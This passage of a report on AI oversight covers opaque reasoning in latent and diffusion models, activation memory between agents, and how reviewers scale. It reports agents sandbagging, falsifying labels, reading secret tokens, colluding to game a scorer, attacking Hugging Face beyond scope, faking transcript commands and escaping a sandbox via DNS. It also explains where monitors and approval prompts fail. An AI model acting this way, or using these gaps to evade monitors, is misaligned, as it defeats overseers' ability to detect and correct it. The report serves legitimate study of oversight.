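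For each position, the model also passes a list of numbers from one revision to the next. The list is an average of the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), weighted by the probability the model gives each token. If it gives "full" a probability of 60% and "faulty" 40%, the list is 0.6 times the embedding of "full" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "faulty". The model can therefore carry both options into the next revision while the visible draft shows only one of them, or neither.

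The model's depth depends almost entirely on whether people can understand these lists. Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 608,016 steps if they can't and 23,571 if they can, compared with 21,235 for the equivalent standard model. The larger figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce that figure to about a third.

To find out which figure is fairer, they removed most of the information from the lists by keeping the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position and flattening the others. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it seems to need only a few candidate words from each list. In responses to 800 user prompts, most of the higher-probability candidates were guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. On their adaptation of OpenAI's 2025 monitorability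 tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the standard model.

Understanding each draft is easier than understanding how one draft led to the next. In ordinary written reasoning, later words cannot affect earlier ones, so an investigator can read from top to bottom. In DiffusionGemma, a conclusion can appear first and shape the steps that seem to lead to it. The finished text might then seem to show how the model reached its conclusion, when it was partly written to justify it. An investigator would need the earlier drafts to check, and those are lost if the developer keeps only the final text.

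Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because nobody trained its intermediate lists to correspond to human language. They doubt that decoding such states can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect decoding to work less well on larger models. They would classify a diffusion model that passes only tokens between revisions as low-depth, though they suspect its reasoning would also be harder to follow.

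The experiments are better evidence about DiffusionGemma, but the stricter rule is more useful to a company deciding whether to train a successor, because the company can't test that model before training it. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for other models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its intermediate states towards the embeddings of real words, and a different design or extensive reinforcement learning could remove that advantage.

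### Continuous latent chains of thought

Coconut, a design from Meta, removes the written reasoning steps. After each forward pass, it feeds its final activations back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. It repeats this for as many steps as needed and produces readable text only when it answers.

A 1,000-step latent chain through 60 layers therefore passes through 60,000 layers without producing readable text. The same model would have to run 20 of its layers 2,998 times per token to reach that depth by looping. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the depth of latent reasoning as O(L × T_cot × (log T + log D)), where T_cot is the number of latent steps. Latent reasoning multiplies the depth of a forward pass by the length of the reasoning, while a recurrent network only adds the two. On Sheffield and colleagues' measure, 1,000 latent steps would take Gemma 3 1B from 1,954 to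 nearly two million. None of the open reasoning models they examined exceeds 17,000.

Latent steps may also drift further from human concepts than written ones. Training improves a network by tracing an error back through the calculation and adjusting the weights. Choosing a token interrupts that trace, so training cannot directly fine-tune one step's output to suit the next step. In Coconut, the trace continues through the latent steps, so training can reshape them into whatever helps the next pass, with no constraint that keeps them close to language.

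Some related designs produce output that looks more like text. In one, the model reasons in invented tokens that have no human meaning. Sheffield and colleagues count these as unreadable, even though each conveys as little information as a word. Another, the full-bandwidth transformer of August 2026, writes ordinary tokens but also passes its final activations to the next step. Raschka reports that a small version wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, although its reasoning was no longer shorter after further training to follow instructions. A company could easily overlook this design because its logs would look normal, even though the model was also passing information through a second, unreadable channel.

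If a model reasons entirely in its activations, CoT monitoring stops working unless someone can decode them. If a coding agent deleted logs, the company using it would still know which command it ran and when. An engineer could ask the agent why, but the answer would be new text, not a record of how it decided. Permissions would work as before and a control protocol would still block forbidden commands, but developers could no longer rule out plans on the grounds that the agent would have had to write them out.

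### Memory and messages made of activations

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the notes are text, they add nothing to opaque serial depth, because people can read any result that passes through them. If an agent stores activations instead, it can continue an unreadable calculation from one session to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no limit on this depth based on the model's layers, context length or width would then apply. A limit could still be based on how many times the agent writes to its memory, but they expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

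This could happen even in a model that otherwise reasons in text. Suppose the 60-layer coding agent updates its memory once a day with a single forward pass. After 200 days, the memory could contain the result of a calculation 12,000 layers long. An engineer who reads the agent's notes today might find a reminder that the backup server is slow on Mondays. If the memory were stored as activations instead, the engineer could read every transcript and still not know what the agent had carried over from the day before. A monitor that judges each session separately wouldn't know either.

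Sheffield and colleagues worry less about slow loops like this than about Coconut, and discuss a looser definition that would permit one step per day or week. They also worry much less about most models that update their own weights during a task. They are more concerned when researchers train a model specifically to make such updates useful later in the task, because the model could then learn to pass unreadable results forward through its weights.

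Agents could send activations to each other in the same way. The longest chain of unreadable messages then determines the depth of the whole group, but depth doesn't measure how much unreadable computation the group does. If 100 agents work in parallel and combine their results in activations, the longest chain may be barely longer than for one agent, while the group does 100 times as much unreadable computation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose also measuring the total computation done by any group of models that interact without readable text.

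Unreadable messages between agents would weaken safeguards that work well on a single agent. Suppose one agent weakens a test and another later submits code that only the weakened test would pass. If they communicate in text, an investigator can check whether they planned it. If they exchange activations, the investigator sees only two ordinary-looking actions and can't tell whether they were coordinated. Sheffield and colleagues expect deeply recurrent models to take a lot of research to build, but think connecting them through activations may then be very easy. They argue that even if developers build such models, it would still be worth keeping the messages between agents in text.

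## Can reviewers rely on actions alone?

A model that does all its reasoning in activations can still cause harm only by sending, changing or running something. A company that controls the model's tools can record each of these actions and block some of them. On this view, overseers who lost access to written reasoning would lose some early warning but could still detect the harm itself. They would also no longer have to worry about whether the text is accurate, because whether a database was deleted doesn't depend on what the model wrote about it.

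The best reply to the argument that oversight depends on the current kind of AI is that a new architecture could make an agent's plans unreadable and still leave the action log looking much as it does today. The company's servers determine which commands an agent can use, and they accept the same commands from a looped transformer, a diffusion model or a design nobody has invented yet.

### What monitors caught when Astra misbehaved

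OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains the most direct evidence. Researchers told Astra to misbehave and compared monitors that were given only its chain of thought, only its actions and their results, or the full record. The main measure was recall, the share of misbehaving runs that a monitor flags.

In one test, researchers planted a honeypot, a vulnerable system outside the agent's task, to see whether the agent would attack it. Astra seldom did so on its own, so the researchers instructed it to. When Astra didn't know about a monitor, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the researchers mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the same monitor missed many more attacks. A monitor that saw everything still had 100% recall, even though some successful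 attacks had no chain of thought and could be detected only from Astra's actions.

In another test, Astra did ordinary coding work in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems while secretly trying to carry out a second task, such as switching off monitoring. Monitors that saw its actions did far better than those that saw only its chain of thought, and Astra almost never got past a sensitive monitor that saw the full record. But some sabotage did not trigger the most urgent alarm in the system OpenAI uses in practice, and in at least one run a monitor with the full record classified a harmful change as legitimate work.

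These results are close to best-case. The researchers built the sensitive monitor for this test and cared little about false alarms. A company's everyday monitor has to cover every kind of misconduct, and it can't alert an engineer each time something looks slightly odd.

The results also seem to conflict with the 2025 tests by Guan and colleagues, in which monitors that saw only actions did worse than those that read the chain of thought. This is probably because the two sets of tests measure different things. Actions are good evidence of what an agent did but much weaker evidence of why. Many of the earlier tests measure whether a monitor can tell what influenced an answer, and an influence may leave no trace in the agent's actions. The sabotage test measures whether a monitor can tell that the agent switched something off, which the agent can only do by acting.

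Action-only monitoring worked better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only part of that improvement is reassuring. In two environments, Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. In a third, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them less skilfully. A later model could easily hide them better.

### Where actions say too little

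Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the clearest case where reviewers cannot rely on actions alone. When OpenAI gave Astra and Sol multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and told them to do badly, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Nothing in the wrong answers showed that they were deliberate.

The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor saw the full record but caught almost none of this sandbagging by either model. On a set of programming tasks, it caught fewer than half of the cases in which Astra underperformed, and only 2.1% when Astra was also told to avoid detection. A specialised monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions, even when Sol had been told to hide it, but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

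Flawed research can also be hard to detect from actions alone. An agent that tests a new safety method has to decide which examples to exclude, how carefully to tune the method it is comparing against, and when to stop. Even if each decision is defensible, together they could make a useless method look good. An engineer can check a program by running it, but research results are often harder to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

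The system card includes one experiment of this kind by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 runs expected at the earlier rate. This suggests that reviewers can learn something about motives from actions alone if they can rerun a task thousands of times under different conditions. But it doesn't settle the question, since a merely careless worker would also take more care after a warning.

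When code is too complex to follow, reviewers have to trust the agent's description, and then they are no longer judging the action.

Harm can also be spread over many steps. Over a week, a coding agent might create a test account, widen the account's permissions for a data transfer, move a log to a new folder and schedule a nightly job. Each change might have a good reason, but together they could let somebody copy customer data unnoticed. A monitor that scores one command at a time would miss this, but one that reviews the whole week might catch it if it can connect the four changes. *CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) found that monitoring the chain of thought improved safety where sabotage was subtle.

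### When intent separates an error from sabotage

Suppose the company asks its coding agent to fix a nightly backup that keeps stopping with an error. The agent finds that the backup stops whenever it reaches a file that another program has locked, so it adds one line to skip locked files. The backup now finishes every night and passes its test. Three weeks later a disk fails, and an engineer discovers that none of the backups contains the customer database, which is locked while it is running.

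The action log is complete and accurate. It records the new line, the time of the change and the successful test, but not whether the agent knew that the database would be left out. If the agent didn't know, it made a mistake that a human engineer could have made. If it knew, it may have cheated by going ahead because the test would pass, or it may have wanted the company to lose its data.

The company's response depends on which of these is true. If the agent made a mistake, the company can correct the line and start testing backups by restoring them. If it cheated, the company should look for other tests it passed the same way. If it intended the damage, the company should take it out of service and treat everything it has touched as suspect.

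A simple calculation shows how much the reasoning could add. Leave cheating aside, and suppose that one such fault in 1,000 is deliberate. An honest agent and a saboteur would have written the same line, so the line itself leaves the estimate at 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the chain of thought mentions that the backup will omit the database. If half of all saboteurs would write this down, and only one honest agent in 1,000 would write it and then carry on, the probability of sabotage is:

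(0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.33

One sentence of reasoning raises the probability of sabotage from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3. If the text doesn't mention the database, the probability falls only to about 1 in 2,000, because half of all saboteurs wouldn't mention it either.

Further actions can supply some of the same evidence. Suppose one in 20 honest mistakes damages backups or security, while a saboteur's faults always do. Three separate faults of this kind would multiply the odds of sabotage by 20³, or 8,000, to about eight to one. But the company would have to find all three faults and connect them, and one misunderstanding, repeated three times by the agent, would produce the same pattern.

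One fair objection is that the company should have tested its backups anyway, and that a restore test would have exposed the fault whatever the agent intended. The agent's motive matters much more when no good test of the result exists, and it also matters when the company has to decide what the agent may do next.

OpenAI's severity scale for misconduct makes a similar distinction. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. For example, when a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, it found a secret access token in a running service and used it to read workplace messages. A reviewer can condemn that without knowing the motive. Level 4, the highest, covers behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, which a single action will rarely reveal. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34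 of Astra's responses at level 3 and none at level 4. The level 3 count is useful evidence about Astra's conduct, but the absence of level 4 flags is only as reliable as the monitor's ability to recognise a plan.

### What the Hugging Face investigation found

The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from agents' reasoning and from their actions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

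OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and helped each other cheat. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to Sol.

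Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, but their actions alone suggested that they wanted the answers. They had broken into a company that hosts datasets and taken private ones, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra admits to having assumed before the investigation that the answers were the goal. But the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board. They wanted to fool the scorer because they believed, wrongly, that it would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw.

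The investigators learned this largely from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Around 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and around 30% solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and the two motives often overlapped. Still, the finding matters in practice, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

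The reasoning also showed what the agents knew and what they decided against. One agent wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person but did not. A list of commands could not have shown that these agents had considered it.

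Some entries in the action records were false. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained such entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler cases. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a human reviewer would have read the same transcripts.

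The agents did not alter their chains of thought. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra describes transcripts in which an agent writes that it is about to fake a command, followed by a command and an output that don't match. The written reasoning helped expose a false record of the agent's actions. The argument for relying on actions assumes that they are more trustworthy than written reasoning, which was not true in these cases.

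Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, lists several reasons this investigation was easier than future ones are likely to be. The first is that the models reasoned and communicated in natural language, whereas future models may reason almost entirely in activations. If these agents had done so, the investigators could still have learned much of the collective plan from the message board, but they would have lost most of the evidence about why individual agents joined and one of their best checks on the action records. If the messages had also been unreadable, the investigators would have had little except commands, some of them false.

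Written reasoning was far from perfect evidence. The AI analysts often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing, and so may have made its motives look better than they were. The investigators also found many snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context. But they could compare what an agent wrote with what it did, which made both records more useful.

### What action review takes for granted

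Action review has its own assumptions, and some depend more than others on the current kind of AI. The safest assumption is that agents act through separate text commands, because most company software already works this way and a company can refuse to give an agent any other means of acting. But reviewers who can read a command can't always read its result. For example, an agent may start training a new model with a single line, and the result is a file of billions of numbers. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, more of their important actions will have results that reviewers can't read.

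Reviewers also need code that they can read. Models write readable code partly because they learned from human programmers, and training that rewards only working programs could weaken this habit, just as it can make written reasoning less readable. The remedy is simpler for code, because developers can reject code that reviewers can't follow, as many companies already do with their human staff. Rewarding a model for a presentable chain of thought risks teaching it to leave things out. Code is what runs, so a model can't leave out the instructions that the program carries out, though it can still write clear code with a subtle flaw.

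Keeping logs trustworthy is mostly a matter of security engineering. The agents in the July incident edited some log files they could reach, but the investigators' transcripts came from a separate source. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent successfully rewriting an earlier entry in those transcripts. To check that their records were nearly complete, they tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. This kind of cross-checking would work just as well on agents that reasoned in activations. More capable agents threaten it because they may gain control of more of the systems that keep the records.

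The assumption most likely to fail is that the reviewer can understand what the agent was trying to do. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they had copies of Sol, which was roughly as capable as the agents under investigation, analyze it. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless title, and one copy described the change without making clear that it was deceptive. A search for falsified commands missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators did not learn about the falsified commands until their third visit.

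Those analysts could at least read the agents' explanations of what they were doing. Without these explanations, they would have had to work out the purpose of long, unfamiliar sequences of commands from the commands alone. Readable reasoning therefore helps even reviewers who are mainly interested in the actions. OpenAI monitors both Astra's reasoning and its actions, but acknowledges in the system card that when a model writes no reasoning, a monitor meant to see everything effectively becomes an action-only monitor.

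## What happens when agents act faster than people can check?

Reviewers can lose track of agents even when every command is clear and every log entry is true, because reading takes time. An engineer can watch one coding agent, but a company running a thousand has to choose which actions its engineers will review, and most of the others will run without anyone reading them.

Four things limit what people can review. Faster agents and more agents produce more actions per hour. The time a person needs to understand an action ranges from seconds for a command that lists files to an afternoon for a large code change. A check adds delay if the agent has to wait for it. And some harm becomes permanent before the check ends. An engineer can restore a deleted log file from a backup, but can't recall a customer list that has reached a stranger's server.

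Easing one limit may not ease the others. If the company hires more reviewers, they can read more actions, but each reviewer still takes just as long to understand a command.

### Fifty reviewers for a thousand agents

Suppose the company runs 1,000 coding agents, and each takes 200 actions an hour. Together they take 200,000 actions an hour. A monitor flags 0.5% of these, and an engineer needs three minutes to judge each flag. That makes 1,000 flags and 3,000 minutes of work every hour, so 50 people must be reviewing at any moment. In general, if *N* agents each take *a* actions an hour, a share *f* of those actions is flagged, and each flag takes *t* minutes to review, the number of reviewers needed is *N* × *a* × *f* × *t* / 60.

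Fifty reviewers is a minimum, because flags arrive irregularly, and if every reviewer is always busy, a queue builds up and never clears. Keeping 50 on duty day and night takes 210 staff working 40 hours a week.

| | 18-second steps | 1.8-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actions an hour, all agents | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Flags an hour at 0.5% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| People reviewing at any moment | 50 | 500 |
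| Share of actions that 50 people could review | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Time added by a two-second check on every step | 11% | 111% |
| Actions by one agent in 30 minutes | 100 | 1,000 |

If the agents become ten times as fast, the company can employ 500 reviewers or raise the monitor's threshold so that it flags a tenth of the share of actions it did before. A stricter threshold misses more harmful actions, and how many more depends on how well the monitor separates them from harmless ones. For illustration, suppose that its suspicion scores for both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that it catches 90% of harmful actions while flagging 0.5% of harmless ones. At a threshold that flags only 0.05% of harmless actions, it would catch about 71% of harmful ones, so the share it misses would nearly triple. If the faster agents took harmful actions as often per step as before, the number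 missed each hour would rise almost thirtyfold.

With a two-second check, a step that used to take 20 seconds takes 3.8, so the agents work about five times as fast as before instead of ten. The company loses nearly half the speed it paid for to waiting, and somebody will probably propose dropping the check.

### How fast and how long agents run

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as standard processing, at up to 750 tokens a second. Until then, customers who wanted such speed usually had to accept a smaller or more specialised model. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would need more than two hours to read what the model can write in one minute.

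Diffusion models, which revise a whole block of text at once, are faster still but less capable. Google DeepMind reports that DiffusionGemma generates over 1,000 tokens a second on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Flennerhag, in *DiffusionGemma*, recommends the standard Gemma 4 models where quality matters most. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports 1,107 tokens a second for a commercial diffusion model. The company compares the model's quality with that of cheaper models such as GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting. All of these figures come from the models' makers.

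Faster writing shortens only the part of each step that an agent spends writing. If an 18-second step includes 12 seconds of writing and 6 seconds of waiting for a test to run, writing 14 times as fast cuts the step to about 7 seconds. It may be easier to reach two million actions an hour by running more agents, as OpenAI did when it started tens of thousands on the ExploitGym benchmark. More agents produce more flags, but a two-second check adds only 11% to each 18-second step.

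Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on how long agents work unattended. It analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Its longest runs, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. In 45 minutes, an agent that acts once every 18 seconds would take 150 actions, and an agent ten times as fast would take 1,500.

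Among nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. People appeared to be involved least often in the most complex tasks, which were the hardest to judge. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude classified the calls and could not see any review that happened later in a customer's own systems.

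### What people do with approval requests

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so even an attentive user might approve that many. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already handled 50 or more requests. Either growing trust in the agent (automation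 bias) or boredom could explain this decline.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so engineers running a company's real servers would probably do better. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Even so, the result is bad enough that a company shouldn't count an approval prompt as a safeguard until it has measured how its own staff respond. In the example above, with a refusal rate of 5%, 50 people working every hour of the day would stop one dangerous action in 20.

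Many users stop reviewing each action. About 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In Anthropic's earlier usage study, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%.

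The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is partly convincing, because these users were clearly paying attention to the work. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections and to stop an agent that was slow or doing too much. But the five reasons listed do not include stopping a dangerous action. Watching also works less well when agents act faster. If each action takes 1.8 seconds and a user needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop the agent, it will have taken five or six more actions by then.

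### Blocking review, later review and sampling

In blocking review, the agent waits until a person or an automated system approves the action. Only this kind of review can prevent a harmful action altogether, but it slows the agent down. A company can limit the delay by holding back only actions it can't undo. In Anthropic's usage study, just 0.8% of tool calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But 0.8% of 200,000 calls an hour is 1,600, and reviewing them at three minutes each would occupy 80 people, more than the monitor's flags did.

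When review happens after the fact, the agent can keep working, but it may do harm before the reviewer finishes. OpenAI relies on this kind of review for much of its internal monitoring. NDTV Profit reports that an AI reviewer checks the company's frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use at the end of each turn, and that OpenAI is moving to reviews at least every 30 minutes. In the example, each agent takes 100 actions in 30 minutes, or 1,000 at the higher speed.

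This kind of review worked in September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training used a misconfigured part of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and according to Business Today a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. Eighteen minutes was soon enough in this case, but an agent trying to copy a file to an outside server could have finished in seconds.

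The amount of warning people get also depends on how fast the attackers act. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked ten times as fast, the 30 hours between the alert in OpenAI's replay and the break-in would have been three. A security team can do a lot in three hours if someone is awake to read the alert. But Diario TI notes that the real attack began in evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, so faster review would have made no difference.

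Sampling means reviewing a random share of actions, including ones that nothing has flagged, but it usually leaves most actions unreviewed. A reviewer who examines 5% of actions has a better than even chance of seeing at least one harmful action only if there are 14 or more (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 0.51). OpenAI sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that its activation probes do not flag, partly because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

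Sampling still works well at scale for measuring how often something goes wrong. If engineers examine 1,000 random actions and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, whether the agents take 200,000 actions an hour or two million. One such review takes 50 working hours. But a rate just under 0.3% would still allow almost 600 harmful actions an hour at the lower speed and almost 6,000 at the higher one.

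Developers can also make more actions reversible, which often takes less work than reviewing them. Version control software, which saves earlier versions of a program's code, lets an engineer undo a bad edit a week later. A company could also keep deleted files for 30 days or hold outgoing emails for an hour. This doesn't help with stolen data, and somebody still has to notice the problem within that time.

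Much of the review of AI-written code already happens late and in bulk. At Nuro, a company that runs research agents overnight, engineers receive the finished changes in the morning. Reviewing finished changes suits people better than approving commands one at a time, because they can see what the whole change is meant to do. But there are also more changes to review. Anthropic reports that teams using automatic approval produce about 25% more pull requests (finished changes submitted for review). A team that used to review 20 changes a day would now have 25, so it would have to spend a quarter more time on review or a fifth less on each change. And if the agents did anything outside the code overnight, such as sending data somewhere, it has already happened by the time engineers review the changes.

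### Replacing the approver with a classifier

Anthropic responded to weak human approval by handing most approvals to AI. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, another AI model, called a classifier, judges the riskier actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. The testers approved 800 of those 937. They caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped just 943.

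Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company kept the delay down. File reads and code edits inside the project skip the classifier, because reads change nothing and version control can reverse the edits. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast first stage that answers yes or no in a single token and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons in writing before it decides. In a test on 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and adding the second stage reduced that to 0.4%.

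The classifier usually sends a blocked action back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer way, and refers it to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This greatly reduces the number of reviewers needed. If 0.4% of the actions in the example were wrongly blocked and an engineer spent three minutes on each, the reviews would occupy 40 people. If engineers reviewed only one in twenty of those blocks, the work would occupy two. If the agents worked ten times as fast, the company would need 20 reviewers, still fewer than it started with.

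In return, the company accepts that the classifier will miss some dangerous actions without anyone knowing. In an early test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Apollo Research later attacked the system with synthetic examples. The miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the system.

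Evidence from ordinary use agrees with the controlled study but is weaker. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every request carefully.

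The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's reasoning or explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and found that the classifier performed worse when they were included. This kind of check would therefore still work if agents no longer wrote out their reasoning, though judging intent from actions alone is difficult.

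### The EU rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

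The requirement is not yet in force. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amending law called the AI Omnibus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists delays in writing technical standards among the reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules cover a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if it is substantially modified after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

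The company's coding agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened job applicants would. Article 14 requires oversight measures that suit that agent's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve each decision. Reviewing decisions before they take effect, reviewing them afterwards or checking a sample might each be enough in the right setting. The article also sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum time for reviewing each one.

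The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must each verify it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. The review work grows in proportion to the number of matches. If each person takes three minutes per match, 1,000 matches an hour will occupy 100 people.

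For everything else, much depends on the word "effectively". Anthropic's testers had a readable command and a button to refuse it, which is roughly what Article 14 requires a provider to supply, but about 86% of them approved a dangerous command. A company that relied on such reviewers could show a regulator that oversight was possible but not that it was effective. Companies could use the same method to find out in advance whether their own oversight works, by planting harmless requests that look dangerous and counting how many their staff refuse. A stop button has a similar weakness, because it helps only if someone notices in time that they should press it.

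### When monitors speed up too

Whatever makes the agents faster can also make their monitors faster. If the two-second check speeds up tenfold along with the agents, it takes 0.2 seconds and again adds 11% to each step. The company can run ten times as many checks for about ten times the computing cost, and the monitors don't get tired. For detection, this reply to the argument about speed is largely right, and Anthropic's results support it.

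But people don't respond faster when agents do. Having a person look at an alert within three minutes is excellent, yet in that time an agent takes 10 actions at the lower speed and 100 at the higher one. The company can let the monitor suspend the agent immediately, and for most work it probably should, since a needless pause does little harm. An engineer then decides only whether the agent may continue. Where pausing is itself dangerous, for example halfway through moving a live database, the monitor has to make a decision that a person used to make.

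People then judge only what the monitors pass on, and they rely on the monitors' descriptions of it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by human response. On sensitive work, the last automated layer compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert anyone. However well responders judge the alerts they receive, they can assess the cases that trigger no alert only if people read random samples themselves. Responders also depend on the monitor's summary, which may leave out a deception, as one AI analyst's summary did in the Hugging Face investigation.

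People can also decide before the agents start what each agent may touch, what it may never do and which plan it should follow. This work doesn't grow with the number of actions, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that users take plans more seriously than individual commands. People also have the most to contribute when reviewing plans, because the classifier's typical mistake was about what the user had agreed to, and the user can clarify that in a sentence. But the engineer who approves a plan has approved only the agent's description of several hundred future actions, and only the monitor will check whether the agent follows it.

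## What could replace readable reasoning?

If agents stop writing down their reasoning, monitors that check whether agents follow their plans could look for the same information in the agents' activations. Developers could also train models to keep their reasoning readable or to report their own misconduct, give agents less access, or rely on the models having good goals. The table applies the same test to each option, and its entries are judgements.

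| Candidate | What it needs | How well it works now | After a change of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | Well for known problems | Works after retraining, if people can still label examples |
| Decoders that turn activations into text | Activations whose content words can express | Good for suggesting explanations, poor on details | Uncertain |
| Training for readable reasoning | A model that reasons in text | Promising in early tests | Fails if the text disappears |
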